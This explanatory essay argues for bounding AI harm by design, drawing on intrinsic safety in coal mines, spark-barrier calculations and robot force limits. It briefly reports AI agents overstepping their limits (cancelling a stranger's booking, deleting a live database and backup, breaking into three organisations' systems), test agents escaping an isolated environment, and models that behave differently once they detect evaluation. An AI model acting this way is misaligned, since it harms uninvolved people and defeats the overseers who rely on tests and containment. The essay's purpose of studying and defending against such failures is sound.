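# Bounding the harm an AI system can do by design rather than by good behaviour

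## Limiting harm by design rather than by good behaviour

Refineries, grain silos and hydrogen plants contain hazardous areas, where the air may hold enough flammable gas or dust to explode. Ordinary electrical equipment is dangerous there because a switch or a broken wire can make a spark. A manufacturer can make sparks rare with better contacts and regular inspection, but safety then depends on the device not sparking. Alternatively, the manufacturer can use intrinsic safety, which means keeping the energy in the circuit too low for a spark to ignite the gas or dust. The plant then doesn't have to assume that the device will never fail.

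Most assurance of AI systems resembles trusting an electrical device because it rarely sparks. Developers train a model to act well, test whether it does, and monitor it in use. Behaviour-based assurance is confidence that rests on such evidence. An AI system is bounded by construction when the harm it can do stays below a stated level for every possible behaviour of its AI component, given stated assumptions about the rest of the system. It is an open question how much of the engineering behind intrinsic safety carries over to robots, industrial controllers, software agents and language models, and the answer probably differs among them.

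The design of some simple systems already limits the harm they can do. In *AI Safety Is a Category Error* (2026), Jeffrey Snover uses an example from a television comedy, an AI model that can output only "HotDog" or "Not HotDog". A more capable model restricted to those two outputs could do no more harm. If an engineer uses the same model to recommend diagnoses in a rural emergency room with no doctor checking, the danger is quite different, though the model has not changed. Snover concludes that safety is a property of systems and never of components. The hot-dog example also implicitly assumes that nobody connects the model's output to anything important.

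### Agents, authority and the enforcement layer

A language model only takes in and produces text, so it cannot delete a file or move money by itself. It becomes an agent when other software turns part of its output into actions. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, describes the usual loop. The model reads its context, which holds the instructions, documents and earlier results. It then writes a tool call, which names an operation, such as sending an email, and supplies the details. Separate software carries out the call and adds the result to the context, and the loop repeats. Nobody fixes the sequence of calls in advance. The context also includes material from strangers, and an attacker can plant text in a web page or a message to steer the model. This is called prompt injection. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more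 than 100 contributors, identifies the ability to act directly on their surroundings as the important difference between agents and earlier generative models.

An agent's authority is the set of actions that the surrounding system will carry out at its request, which can be much broader than what the user wants or the instructions permit. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, describe an Australian who was fourth on the waitlist for a gym class and asked an agent whether it could move him up. The booking service did not check whether the agent had the right to cancel other people's reservations, so the agent cancelled the one at the front of the queue. The user had not asked for this and immediately told the agent to undo it, but it could not. Cancelling a stranger's booking was within the agent's authority because the service would carry out the request, whatever anyone had intended. Jarmak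 (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, draws the same lesson from a more damaging incident, in which an agent deleted a company's live database and its backup because a single credential gave access to both. A warning in the agent's instructions would not have changed what that credential allowed it to do.

The enforcement layer is the hardware or software outside the AI model that enforces the limit. One example is a separate program that must approve each deletion before it happens. An instruction such as "always ask before deleting" is not part of the layer, because the model can ignore it. In Muruaga's terms, the model has to stay outside its own trust boundary. *Parallax* (2026) extends the point to training, which improves a model's judgments but does not constrain its actions.

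In a physical plant, the enforcement layer may use only technology that predates modern AI. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) presents a system that forecasts for human operators how leaking hydrogen will spread. The emergency shutdown runs independently on a conventional safety controller, so a bad forecast cannot disable it. A bad forecast can still mislead an operator, and the shutdown limits harm only from accidents it can stop.

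### Two claims about the same system

Let B be the set of all behaviours of the AI component: every sequence of outputs it could send through its channels, including those an attacker would choose. Let E be the set of environments that satisfy the stated assumptions about such things as the wiring of the enforcement layer, the equipment connected to it, and the number of its parts that have failed. Write H(b, e) for the harm that follows when behaviour b meets environment e. The system is bounded by construction at level h if

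H(b, e) ≤ h for every b in B and every e in E.

The corresponding behaviour-based claim is

P(H > h) ≤ p,

where the probability runs over the behaviours and environments that people expect in use.

The bound contains no probability for the AI's conduct, so it still holds if someone successfully attacks the model or a new version replaces it behind the same channels. All the uncertainty is in E, which has to include the assumption that no output of the AI can alter the enforcement layer. That assumption can be false. Lu and Bengio report that in 2026, OpenAI's test agents, which people had believed were confined, escaped an isolated environment through an unknown flaw in its package-installation service.

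Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, describe a similar idea, which they call isolation. The developer argues that the AI can influence the world only through a few intended channels, and that it is incapable of causing an unacceptable outcome through them. They rate the argument strong in practicality and maximum strength, but weak in scalability. The word "incapable" allows the developer to appeal to the AI's lack of skill, which the definition above rules out because B contains every output, however ingenious.

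The two claims can lead to different decisions. For example, a company might want an agent to pay 50,000 refunds a year, averaging $20 each, and would fail if it lost $2 million.

- In design A, the agent pays from the main account, which holds $10 million. Suppose the evidence supports a chance of at most one in 500,000, per refund, of a serious failure, and suppose that such a failure empties the account.
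- In design B, the agent pays from a separate account that a clerk tops up to $20,000 once a week, and it can reach no other money. Nobody has any idea how well this agent behaves.

If failures are independent, the chance of at least one among n refunds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, or 9.5 per cent a year for design A. The expected loss is then at most about $950,000. The worst possible year under design B costs 52 × $20,000, or $1.04 million, and happens only if the agent wastes all the money without the clerk noticing. Design A looks slightly better on expected loss, but it carries up to a 9.5 per cent chance each year of ending the company, which design B cannot do. A firm with $50 million in reserve might reasonably choose A, because under B legitimate refunds stop whenever the account is empty.

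The figure of one in 500,000 is also hard to verify. To support it at 95 per cent confidence through testing alone, the company would need about 1.5 million trial refunds without a failure, equivalent to thirty years' business. A thousand trials without a failure would rule out only failure rates above about 0.3 per cent. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that safety evaluations typically use hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. As a partial remedy, they measured how probable a harmful answer was for each query, not just whether one occurred, and extrapolated from the most dangerous queries in a small sample. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk across 90,000, 86 per cent of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

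The method improves behaviour-based assurance, but it assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. It also requires the model to behave the same way in testing and in real use. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), the announcement of an expert assessment chaired by Yoshua Bengio, reports that some models can now tell evaluation from deployment and change their behaviour accordingly.

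*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) borrows a formula from credit risk. Expected harm is roughly the probability of a harmful action, times its severity, times its "blast radius", the number of records, accounts or dollars within reach. Training and testing are meant to lower the probability, while design B limits the blast radius. Permissions that an agent holds but never uses add to the blast radius, because an attacker can activate them. Evidence about the agent's behaviour is still useful in design B, because the company can't infer from a $20,000 limit on losses how often it will lose $15,000.

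### How the idea came into AI research

In *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (2016), Varshney, then at IBM, brought the vocabulary of safety engineering to machine learning. He defined safety as the reduction of both risk and uncertainty for outcomes severe enough to count as harm, and adopted four strategies from the engineering literature. Inherently safe design removes a hazard instead of controlling it, as in an airship built without hydrogen. Safety reserves are margins, such as the ratio between the load that breaks a beam and the load it is meant to carry. A system with "safe fail" remains safe when it stops working, as a fuse does. Procedural safeguards are audits, training and warning signs.

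Three of the four have fairly direct counterparts in Varshney's account. A machine-learning method can optimise for the worst plausible data instead of the average, a model can decline to answer and pass the case to a person, and outsiders can audit open code. The fourth, inherently safe design, takes on a different meaning. For an airship, it means leaving out a hazardous gas, but Varshney used it to mean leaving out misleading patterns that a model picks up from its training data, by using models that people can interpret and inputs that have a causal link to the outcome. In *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016) added that explaining a complex model afterwards does not qualify, because the explanation is not the rule that the model actually uses. These measures make a model's behaviour easier to foresee, but they do not limit the consequences when the model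 is wrong, since an interpretable model that controls a valve can open it just as far as an opaque one.

Later work on the model mostly kept that reading. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) adopted the four strategies, but judged inherently safe AI to be far out of reach and moved on to margins and safe failure. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) used Scientist AI, a proposed model that explains and predicts but pursues no goals, as its main example of "safety by design". Lu and Bengio would use such a model to judge an agent's proposed actions, alongside permissions and other external controls. The permissions could support a bound in the sense defined above, but the judging model could not, because its protection depends on its forecasts being right.

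Work on machinery and whole systems has stayed closer to limiting harm by design. Adler and Klaes (2022), in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, describe the order of precedence in the machinery standard ISO 12100. Inherently safe design comes first, such as a weaker motor that limits how hard a collision can be. Protective devices come next, such as a light barrier that triggers a shutdown, followed by information for users about the remaining risk. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that a training objective can make unsafe output less likely but cannot guarantee its absence, so designers should look for hazards in the system around the model. In December 2024 the Centre for Assuring Autonomy, a partnership between the University of York and Lloyd's Register Foundation, published a white paper on guardrails,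 which it called a growing trend in discussions of the risks in AI models. A guardrail such as a spending limit is part of the system's design, even though it sits outside the model and the word "guardrail" suggests something added to a finished design. The device that limits a circuit's energy is similarly part of an intrinsically safe installation.

In *Unsafe at any AUC* (AUC is a common score for model accuracy), Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) draw on the study of disasters such as Bhopal and the Challenger explosion. They argue that it is better to design a system so that points of hazard do not exist, and that AI research and development "under-attend this design-level approach to safety." Muruaga's work shows that this criticism is already a little out of date for agent software. Kroll and colleagues would also be unlikely to fully support a purely technical programme, because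 they hold that accidents arise from organisations and incentives as much as from equipment, and that engineers can reduce risk but never solve it.

### The argument in five premises

The case for building AI systems on the model of intrinsically safe equipment rests on five premises.

1. Serious harm requires more than some amount of a measurable quantity.
2. Parts that do not depend on the AI can cap that quantity, even when things fail.
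3. Limits on the parts add up to a limit on the whole.
4. People can verify the limit before use and maintain it in service.
5. The system is still useful under the limit.

The first three premises yield the bound. If Q(b, e) is the quantity and q is the threshold, premise 1 is that H(b, e) exceeds h only if Q(b, e) exceeds q. Premises 2 and 3 together imply that Q(b, e) is at most q for every behaviour and every permitted environment, so H(b, e) never exceeds h. Premise 4 gives people grounds to believe that the bound holds for an actual machine, and premise 5 gives them a reason to build the machine.

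In an electrical circuit the quantity is the energy available to a spark, and in the refund example it is money. A page of instructions for making a poison has no obvious equivalent. Varshney's threshold doesn't supply one, because it separates serious harms from trivial ones, whereas premise 1 requires a threshold in whatever causes the harm.

Muruaga provides direct evidence on premise 2 for software agents. The study tested an enforcement layer by inserting an attacker's tool call after the agent's first legitimate one, so the result did not depend on whether the attacker could trick the model. Across four simulated workplaces, the success rate of attempts to send data out fell from between 75 and 100 per cent to zero. Destructive actions fell from 38.6 to 4.0 per cent, which is a large reduction but not a bound. The formal guarantees also assume that the attacker cannot compromise the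 enforcement layer.

Muruaga's motivating case shows how premise 3 can fail. An agent with permission to read confidential files and send email can leak the files without exceeding either permission. Premise 4 can fail for more ordinary reasons. Lu and Bengio describe security evaluations of Anthropic's models in which the agents' instructions said the machines were cut off from the public Internet, but a configuration error had left them connected. The agents broke into the systems of three real organisations.

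Most designs may fail at premise 5. Adler and Klaes find that inherently safe design "very often" reduces an autonomous system's usefulness too much. For example, a robot gripper with a permanent limit on speed and force is safer beside a worker but always slower. Muruaga's enforcement layer lowered the agents' success at their legitimate tasks by 8.6 percentage points in one setting and 13.9 in another. But a limit can also make a system more useful. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) gives the example of Codex CLI, a coding agent whose "full-auto" mode is acceptable only because a sandbox, a closed-off area of the computer, contains the damage it can do. Without the sandbox, a programmer would have to approve the agent's steps one by one.

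## How an intrinsically safe circuit limits energy

Intrinsic safety grew out of research on the electric bells that British coal miners used for signalling. A pair of bare wires ran along the underground haulage roads, where engines pulled trains of coal. To signal to the engine driver, a miner bridged the wires with a knife or a file, which completed a circuit and rang a bell. The wires sparked, and the bell sparked too, because the contact that drove its hammer kept breaking and remaking the circuit.

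On 14 October 1913, an explosion at the Senghenydd colliery in South Wales killed 439 people, and the next day falling stone killed a man working at the fire. According to extracts from the official inquiry in the trade weekly The Colliery Guardian's *Reports on the Senghenydd Explosion* (1914), no disaster in British mining had killed more people.

Nobody established what ignited the gas. Redmayne, the Chief Inspector of Mines, thought that a heavy fall of rock had released it, and that the only apparent sources of ignition were the signalling equipment and sparks from the rock. In his conclusions, printed in The Colliery Guardian (1914), he was astonished that the managers had tolerated any sparks, since a bell had already caused an explosion at Bedwas colliery in 1912. Evan Williams, who chaired the regional coal owners' association and sat as an assessor at the inquiry, ruled out the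 bells and blamed an open lamp. A century later, CEP Magazine's *Process Safety Beacon* listed the bell only as a possible cause.

Williams had an obvious interest in the answer, but he was right about voltage, which much of the argument concerned. The colliery's electricians had never measured more than 9 volts, and an experiment with a Senghenydd bell had ignited gas at 13½ volts but not below. In his dissent, published in The Colliery Guardian (1914), Williams objected that voltage was only one factor and not the most important, since 9 volts with one combination of batteries, wires and bell could be more dangerous than 12 volts with another.

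Thornton, a professor of electrical engineering in Newcastle, gave evidence that pointed towards a solution. The Colliery Guardian (1914) reported that his best method of protecting a bell left a small spark that would not ignite gas. Eliminating the spark would have taken more power than was desirable.

### The bell experiments of 1914 to 1916

The chemist R. V. Wheeler tested a Senghenydd bell for the inquiry. He placed the signal wires in a chamber of methane and air and added battery cells until the spark ignited the gas. The Colliery Guardian (1914) reports that with only the bell's own 10 ohms of resistance, ignition took three cells, which supplied 4.5 volts and 0.45 amperes. When he added 50 ohms, it took fifteen cells, which supplied 22.5 volts and 0.35 amperes. The voltage had risen fivefold, while the current had fallen by less than a quarter. Wheeler concluded that there would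 be little risk below 25 volts if added resistance kept the current under 0.30 amperes.

Wheeler's experiments also showed why the earlier ones had understated the danger. Near the limit, he had to make 30 or 40 contacts by hand to produce an ignition, but a machine that broke the circuit in a regular way produced one on the first or second attempt. The colliery's 9 volts was twice what he needed for ignition, although old cells supplied much less once current was flowing.

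Wheeler then compared two bells with the same resistance but different inductance. Inductance, measured in henries, is a coil's tendency to resist changes in current. A coil with inductance L carrying current I stores energy of ½LI² in its magnetic field. The Senghenydd bell, at 0.344 henries, ignited gas at 0.45 amperes, while the other bell, at 0.135 henries, needed 0.70 amperes. The stored energy at ignition was nearly the same, about 35 and 33 millijoules, although the currents and voltages differed greatly.

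Stored energy was not a reliable measure either. Wheeler and Thornton later varied the number of turns on a single bell's coil, and The Colliery Guardian (1916) printed the results. The igniting current fell from 0.82 amperes at 0.27 henries to 0.09 amperes at 2 henries, so the stored energy at ignition fell from about 91 millijoules to 8. Wheeler and Thornton found that energy determined ignition when the circuit broke slowly, but that the product of inductance and current mattered more when it broke quickly.

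The shape and material of the contacts mattered too, as did how rapidly they sparked. In coal gas experiments reported by The Colliery Guardian (1916), a current of about 0.4 amperes at 9 volts ignited the gas at once. At 7 volts, single sparks made by hand did not ignite it, but the bell's rapid trembler did after one second. At 5 volts the trembler took ten seconds. Drawing a rough file across two wires also makes a rapid series of sparks. *Investigations into a System of Electric Bell Signalling for Use in Collieries* (Watts, 1914) describes an apparent cure that failed for a similar reason. Watts connected a capacitor, a device that stores electric charge, across the signal wires, and ten cells could no longer cause an explosion when the two smooth wires touched. When he replaced one wire with a piece of steel file, three cells were enough to cause one.

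Wheeler and Thornton eventually recommended that engineers choose the resistance of the bell so that even a short circuit could not draw the lowest current that would ignite gas. This limit would hold however the miner made the contact. It was difficult to achieve because, according to The Colliery Guardian's *Electric Signalling in Mines* (1916), many existing bells needed nearly as much current to ring as would ignite gas, and some needed more. But one manufacturer had wound a bell with brass wire, which has about six times the resistance of copper. This bell still rang with a further 200 ohms in the circuit, and a 25-volt battery of wet cells could not ignite gas through it.

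The law at the time limited the voltage of signalling circuits to 25 volts but did not limit their current. Wheeler and Thornton doubted that lowering the voltage limit would be wise. Some ordinary bells were dangerous at 3 or 4 volts, while better designs were safe at 25, so a limit of 15 volts would have made most bells work less well without making the mines safer.

### Why a weak spark does not ignite gas

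A spark heats a small pocket of gas until it burns. The burning gas releases heat, while the cold gas around it and the metal contacts carry heat away. If the pocket is large enough, the flame produces heat faster than it loses it and spreads without more energy from the spark. Otherwise, the pocket cools and the flame goes out. The minimum ignition energy is the least spark energy that can start a spreading flame in the most easily ignited mixture of a gas with air.

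The current needed to ignite a mixture of gas and air depends on its proportions. Thornton (1914), in *The Limiting Conditions for the Safe Use of Electricity in Coal Mining*, found that at 100 volts, 1 ampere could ignite air containing 8 per cent methane, but air containing 14 per cent required 2.1 amperes. Since nobody can control the mixture in a leak, engineers have to assume the one that ignites most easily.

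The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Explosive Atmospheres* (2008) reproduces the 2006 edition of IEC 60079-11, the international standard for intrinsic safety. Its curve for hydrogen in circuits with coils corresponds to an ignition energy of 40 microjoules, roughly what a one-gram paper clip gains by falling four millimetres. The figure for methane in mines is 525 microjoules. Wheeler's bells stored more than sixty times that much when they ignited methane, probably because most of the energy went into the iron core and the contacts instead of the gas.

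An engineer can't measure the energy of every spark a circuit might make, so the standard limits voltage, current, capacitance and inductance, which together determine how much energy a spark can receive. The form of each limit depends on how the circuit delivers energy.

- A **resistive circuit** stores almost nothing. When a contact opens, the spark draws energy directly from the supply for the brief time that it lasts. At low voltage it hardly forms at all, and the standard treats 4.5 volts as too low to strike an arc without inductance. Wheeler's bell ignited gas at 4.5 volts because its coil added a much higher voltage of its own.
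- A **capacitive circuit** stores energy of ½CV², where C is the capacitance and V the voltage. It releases the energy when a contact closes. The discharge can be very fast, and a resistor back at the power supply does nothing to slow it.
- An **inductive circuit** releases its ½LI² when a contact opens. The collapsing magnetic field produces a voltage that keeps the current flowing across the gap. In good bells, Thornton (1915), in *A New Battery Signalling Bell*, found that this voltage reached about ten times that of the battery.

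A worked example in the standard shows that checking only the supply can be misleading. A 30-volt battery feeds a circuit in a mine through a 10,000-ohm resistor, so the battery can never supply more than 3 milliamperes. The supply alone is safe by a factor of more than 100. The designer then adds a 10-microfarad capacitor on the far side of the resistor. The battery charges it slowly, but a short circuit empties it all at once, and at 30 volts 7.2 microfarads is enough to ignite the gas. One remedy is to put a 5.6-ohm resistor next to the capacitor to limit the discharge.

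### Ignition curves and gas groups

An ignition curve separates sparks that ignite a gas from those that do not. For a resistive circuit, it plots the lowest current that has ignited the gas in a spark test against the supply voltage. In an early version for methane, which Thornton published as a table, the igniting current fell from 2.5 amperes at 50 volts to 1 ampere at 100 volts and 0.2 amperes at 500 volts. The curve relates capacitance to voltage for a capacitive circuit, and inductance to current for an inductive circuit.

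The resistive curve is very steep at low voltages. For hydrogen, the standard's igniting current falls from 1,800 milliamperes at 14 volts to 180 milliamperes at 28 volts. A power limit alone would be a poor substitute for the curve, because the 14-volt circuit could supply 25 watts on short circuit and the 28-volt circuit only 5, yet both are at the point of ignition.

The curve also applies only to a supply that behaves like a battery with a resistor in series. Many electronic supplies hold the current constant until the voltage reaches its maximum. They can deliver more power into a spark than a supply limited by a resistor can, and according to the standard, the permitted current for some of them is only a fifth of the value on the curve.

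Gases differ in how easily they ignite. In an early measurement, Watts compared methane with coke-oven gas, which was nearly half hydrogen. At the trembler of an ordinary bell, four cells ignited the coke-oven gas, but even twelve did not ignite methane. At the signal wires, four cells were enough to ignite the coke-oven gas and nine were enough to ignite methane. Watts reasoned that any system safe in coke-oven gas would also be safe in methane.

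The standard applies the same reasoning to groups of gases, with one curve for each group, based on one of the group's most easily ignited gases. Equipment that is safe for hydrogen is therefore also safe from spark ignition in the less sensitive groups. The table gives the current permitted in a resistive circuit at 24 volts, including a safety factor of 1.5, and the most energy the standard allows in a piezoelectric crystal, which produces a voltage when struck.

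| Gas group | Typical gas | Permitted current at 24 V | Permitted energy in a crystal |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| I (mines) | Methane | 705 mA | 1,500 µJ |
| IIA | Propane | 597 mA | 950 µJ |
| IIB | Ethylene | 433 mA | 250 µJ |
| IIC | Hydrogen | 174 mA | 50 µJ |

The permitted energy varies by a factor of 30 between mines and hydrogen, but the permitted current varies only by a factor of four. The 50 microjoules allowed in a crystal is also slightly more than the 40 microjoules at which a coil can ignite hydrogen. A single energy threshold is therefore a simplification, and engineers use several, each for a type of gas and a way of releasing the energy.

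### Why hot surfaces need a separate limit

A circuit that can't make a dangerous spark may still ignite gas by heating a component. Limiting spark energy does not limit the temperature a resistor reaches under a small, steady current. A spark has to deliver its energy in a very short time, but a hot surface can warm the gas next to it for hours.

Gases that ignite easily from a spark don't always ignite easily from heat. Hydrogen needs very little spark energy, but a hot surface normally has to exceed 500 °C to ignite it. Diethyl ether needs a stronger spark but ignites at under 200 °C. Equipment therefore carries a temperature class as well as a gas group. The classes run from T1, with a maximum surface temperature of 450 °C, to T6, with a maximum of 85 °C. T4, a common class for instruments, allows 135 °C.

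Whether a hot object ignites gas also depends on its size, because a small one heats less gas and loses heat easily. The limit for T5 is normally 100 °C, but the standard lets a component with a surface smaller than 10 square centimetres reach 150 °C. A designer can control these temperatures by limiting the power that reaches the instrument, using the same barrier that limits its sparks.

### A barrier worked through with numbers

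A barrier sits in the safe area, between the ordinary control equipment and the cable to the hazardous area. The common type contains a fuse, Zener diodes and a resistor. Suppose the diodes limit the voltage to 28 volts and the resistor is 300 ohms.

Current from the control equipment first passes through the fuse, then reaches the Zener diodes, which are connected between the line and earth. A Zener diode carries almost no current until the voltage across it reaches a set value, and then it conducts freely. If someone accidentally connects 250-volt mains to the barrier, the diodes divert the current to earth and hold the line at 28 volts. The resistor comes last, between the diodes and the hazardous area, so it never has more than 28 volts across it.

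The fuse protects the diodes, which would overheat if they carried a large current for long. It melts far too late to limit the spark. Mains at 250 volts has a peak of about 354 volts, so a fuse with a resistance of 20 ohms would let through nearly 18 amperes at first. The standard requires proof, from the diode maker's data or by test, that the diodes can withstand such a current until the fuse melts. The test consists of five pulses, each lasting at least 50 microseconds. Manufacturers usually fit more than one diode in case one fails. The barrier also needs a sound connection to earth, because the diodes cannot divert the current without it.

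The largest current that can enter the hazardous area is the one that flows when someone short-circuits the cable:

I = V/R = 28/300 = 0.093 amperes, or 93 milliamperes.

The greatest power is not available on a short circuit, where the voltage is zero, or on an open circuit, where the current is zero. It occurs when the load has the same resistance as the barrier and receives half the voltage and half the current:

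P = V²/4R = 28²/1,200 = 0.65 watts.

Annex A of the standard gives 180 milliamperes as the igniting current for group IIC at 28 volts. Dividing that by the safety factor of 1.5 gives a limit of 120 milliamperes. The barrier's 93 milliamperes is below the limit, so its output can't ignite hydrogen by a resistive spark. A resistor of 234 ohms would have been just enough to meet the limit.

The cable has capacitance because its two conductors lie side by side. For group IIC at 28 volts, the standard permits about 0.083 microfarads with the safety factor included, which would store about 33 microjoules. A cable with 200 picofarads per metre would reach this limit at 415 metres. An instrument with an internal capacitance of 1,200 picofarads would reduce that length by six metres.

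A similar calculation gives a rough limit on inductance. With the safety factor, the current is 140 milliamperes, and at that current a coil of about 4 millihenries stores 40 microjoules. The Senghenydd bell had more than eighty times that inductance. Behind this barrier it would store about 1.5 millijoules, which exceeds even the methane limit of 525 microjoules, although the current would be far below the 0.30 amperes that Wheeler considered fairly safe.

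These values are from 2006, and a designer today would need the current tables. IEC (2023), the seventh edition, replaced the 2011 edition and reorganised the text. SIST's *Explosive atmospheres* (2022), the Slovenian standards body's page on the final draft, lists diode barriers and an annex of ignition curves in the contents of an earlier draft. The circuits must now be incapable of causing "ignition" of the surrounding atmosphere, where the 2006 wording was "an explosion". According to the list of changes from Bureau of Indian Standards (2024), the new edition also excludes catalytic elements for hydrogen. Some gas detectors measure gas by burning a little of it with these elements, so limiting sparks is not enough to make them safe.

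### What the instrument is free to do

The calculations above do not depend on what the instrument beyond the barrier is for. A pressure sensor, a valve positioner or a small computer running faulty software can't draw more than 93 milliamperes or 0.65 watts from the barrier, whether it draws a steady current, switches on and off thousands of times a second, or short-circuits its own terminals. The standard also counts breaking, shorting or earthing the cable as part of normal operation. The limit has to hold for anything the instrument does, just as the definition of bounded by construction requires a limit to hold for anything the AI does.

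This freedom depends on the instrument storing little energy. The barrier limits how fast energy arrives, but not the total. At 0.65 watts, 40 microjoules arrives about every 60 microseconds for as long as the instrument is switched on. This is harmless if the instrument uses the energy as it arrives. But a capacitor of 10 microfarads could charge through the barrier in about a hundredth of a second and then release nearly 4 millijoules in a single spark. An internal battery would be worse, because its energy never passes through the barrier.

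An assessor therefore still has to examine the instrument's hardware to determine how much energy it can store, how fast that energy can escape and how hot the parts can become, including after specified faults. The assessor does not have to know whether the pressure reading is correct or whether the software has errors, unless the hardware lets the software connect something that stores energy.

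The limit has little effect on many instruments. A common type reports its measurement as a current between 4 and 20 milliamperes. At 20 milliamperes, the 300-ohm resistor takes up 6 volts, so a 24-volt supply still leaves 18 volts for the cable and the instrument.

### Containing the explosion instead

Motors and most industrial lighting need much more power than a barrier can pass. A one-kilowatt motor uses about 1,500 times the maximum output of the barrier described above, and no choice of resistor would let the barrier safely supply that much. Power-i, a newer form of intrinsic safety that cuts the supply when a spark begins, allows more power but has to react before the spark can ignite the gas.

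The usual alternative for such equipment is a flameproof enclosure, a heavy metal case built to contain an explosion. Gas can enter the case, where a spark may ignite it. The case withstands the pressure, and its joints are so narrow that escaping gases cool before they can ignite the atmosphere outside. The Safety in Mines Research Board traced the principle to the miner's flame safety lamp, whose wire gauze kept an explosion of gas inside the lamp.

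Whether a case can contain an explosion may depend on whether the equipment inside is running. In German tests reported in The Colliery Guardian in 1916, a motor's case survived an internal explosion while the motor was at rest, but another explosion blew the cover off while it was running. The moving parts had stirred the gas, which made it burn faster and probably raised the pressure. The shape of the case also mattered because an explosion in one compartment could compress the gas in the next before igniting it. An engineer designing a flameproof case therefore has to work out how violent the worst explosion could be, whereas an intrinsically safe circuit is meant to prevent any explosion.

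An enclosure also protects only what is inside it. Watts tested a bell in a cast-iron case, sealed with vaseline to keep the gas out, and it did not ignite coke-oven gas even with fourteen cells. But when he put bare signal wires in the gas and connected them to such bells, two to four cells caused an explosion. Enclosing the wires would have made them useless for signalling. He also pointed out that the case gave no protection once removed. For the same reason, workers normally have to disconnect flameproof equipment before opening it, but they can often adjust an intrinsically safe circuit with the power on.

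Engineers sometimes combine the two methods. One of the standard's examples is a power supply inside a flameproof case, with an intrinsically safe output of at most 36 volts, 100 milliamperes and 0.9 watts. The case contains any explosion among the high-power parts, and the output cable carries too little energy to start one.

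## What could be limited in an AI system

Intrinsic safety depends on three properties of spark energy: a spark with too little energy cannot ignite the gas, engineers can calculate how much energy a circuit can deliver, and a barrier can cap that amount whatever the instrument does. To bound an AI system in the same way, a designer needs a quantity with all three properties. Physical energy is the natural choice when the AI controls a machine. But many AI systems do harm by spending money, changing records or telling people things, and for these the right quantity to cap is much less obvious.

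### Energy limits for robots

Most industrial robots work behind fences, but collaborative robots work beside people. One way to make this acceptable is power and force limiting, which allows collisions but keeps them too gentle to hurt. ISO, the international standards body, set the limits in a 2016 technical specification, ISO/TS 15066, and kept them unchanged in its robot safety standard ISO 10218-2:2025. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, the European Union formally recognised that standard in September 2026.

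The harm threshold is the onset of pain, which normally comes before injury. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026) traces the specification's limits to a study at the University of Mainz, where researchers pressed slowly on 29 parts of the body in 100 healthy adults and recorded the force and pressure at which pain began. For contacts shorter than half a second, the specification allows at least twice as much, because tissue tolerates a brief load better.

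The force arises only once the robot has hit someone, so engineers convert it into a limit on speed. They treat the robot and the body part as two masses with a spring between them, which represents the soft tissue. When a robot of mass m_R hits a body part of mass m_H at speed v, the spring compresses until both are moving at the same speed. By conservation of momentum, the energy stored in the tissue at that moment is

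U = ½μv², where μ = m_R m_H/(m_R + m_H).

A spring of stiffness k stores F²/2k when it pushes back with force F. If F is the largest painless force, the highest permissible speed is therefore

v = F/√(μk).

The masses are effective masses, which count only the part of the robot or body involved in the collision. The specification gives 2 kilograms for a forearm and estimates the robot's effective mass as half the mass of its moving parts plus its full load. A robot with 12 kilograms of moving parts and a 2-kilogram load has an effective mass of 8 kilograms, so μ is 1.6 kilograms. If the forearm can briefly take 320 newtons and has a stiffness of 40 newtons per millimetre, the tissue can absorb 1.28 joules and the robot may move at up to about 1.3 metres per second.

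The limit is much lower if the forearm is trapped against a table. The contact may last, so the permitted force falls to 160 newtons. The arm also can't recoil, so it absorbs all the energy of the 8-kilogram robot, and the safe speed is only 0.28 metres per second. Zanella and colleagues recommend this calculation, but point out that the specification changes only the force, not the masses. Following the specification would permit 0.63 metres per second in this example, and a trapped arm hit at that speed would receive about 360 newtons.

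None of these calculations depends on why the robot is moving. If something outside the AI holds the speed below the limit, a learned controller can choose any motion. One method in the review gives the controller a virtual "energy tank", a software record of how much energy it has left to move the robot. The amount in the tank at the start caps the energy the controller can use, even while it is still learning. But engineers often can't tell how much energy a task will need, and a tank that starts with a very large amount never restrains the robot.

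The speed limit has to be safe for the worst motion the AI could choose, and the robot's effective mass changes with its pose. ISO's estimate of that mass is usually too cautious, but in some poses the true mass is higher, so the calculated speed limit is too high. On a fixed production line, a programmer can avoid those poses, but a designer who makes no assumptions about the AI's behaviour has to calculate the limit for the worst pose.

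A speed cap that lets the robot move faster when nobody is near, or when it would hit a chest instead of a face, depends on the system recognising people correctly. Adler and Klaes report that machine-learning classifiers typically have error rates between one in ten and one in a thousand, while safety engineers expect the most critical protective functions to fail less than once in 10,000 demands.

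A weak robot avoids this problem, and is about as close as robotics comes to an intrinsically safe circuit. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1, the companion standard for the robots themselves, adds a class for robots too weak to pose a significant hazard, and IBF Solutions says that their control systems face lighter requirements. According to ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025*, the standard specifies a test of the greatest force such a robot can exert.

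### Sharp tools and steady pushes

Even a weak robot can be dangerous if it holds a knife. The same energy that causes sharp pain through a needle may cause none through a foam ball, because the ball spreads the force over a larger area. Under the specification's pressure limits, the permitted speed is proportional to the contact area, so a speed that is safe with a padded gripper may be unsafe with a narrow-edged one. The 2025 standard therefore no longer classifies a robot as collaborative in itself, and engineers have to assess the whole application, including the tool and whatever the robot is carrying.

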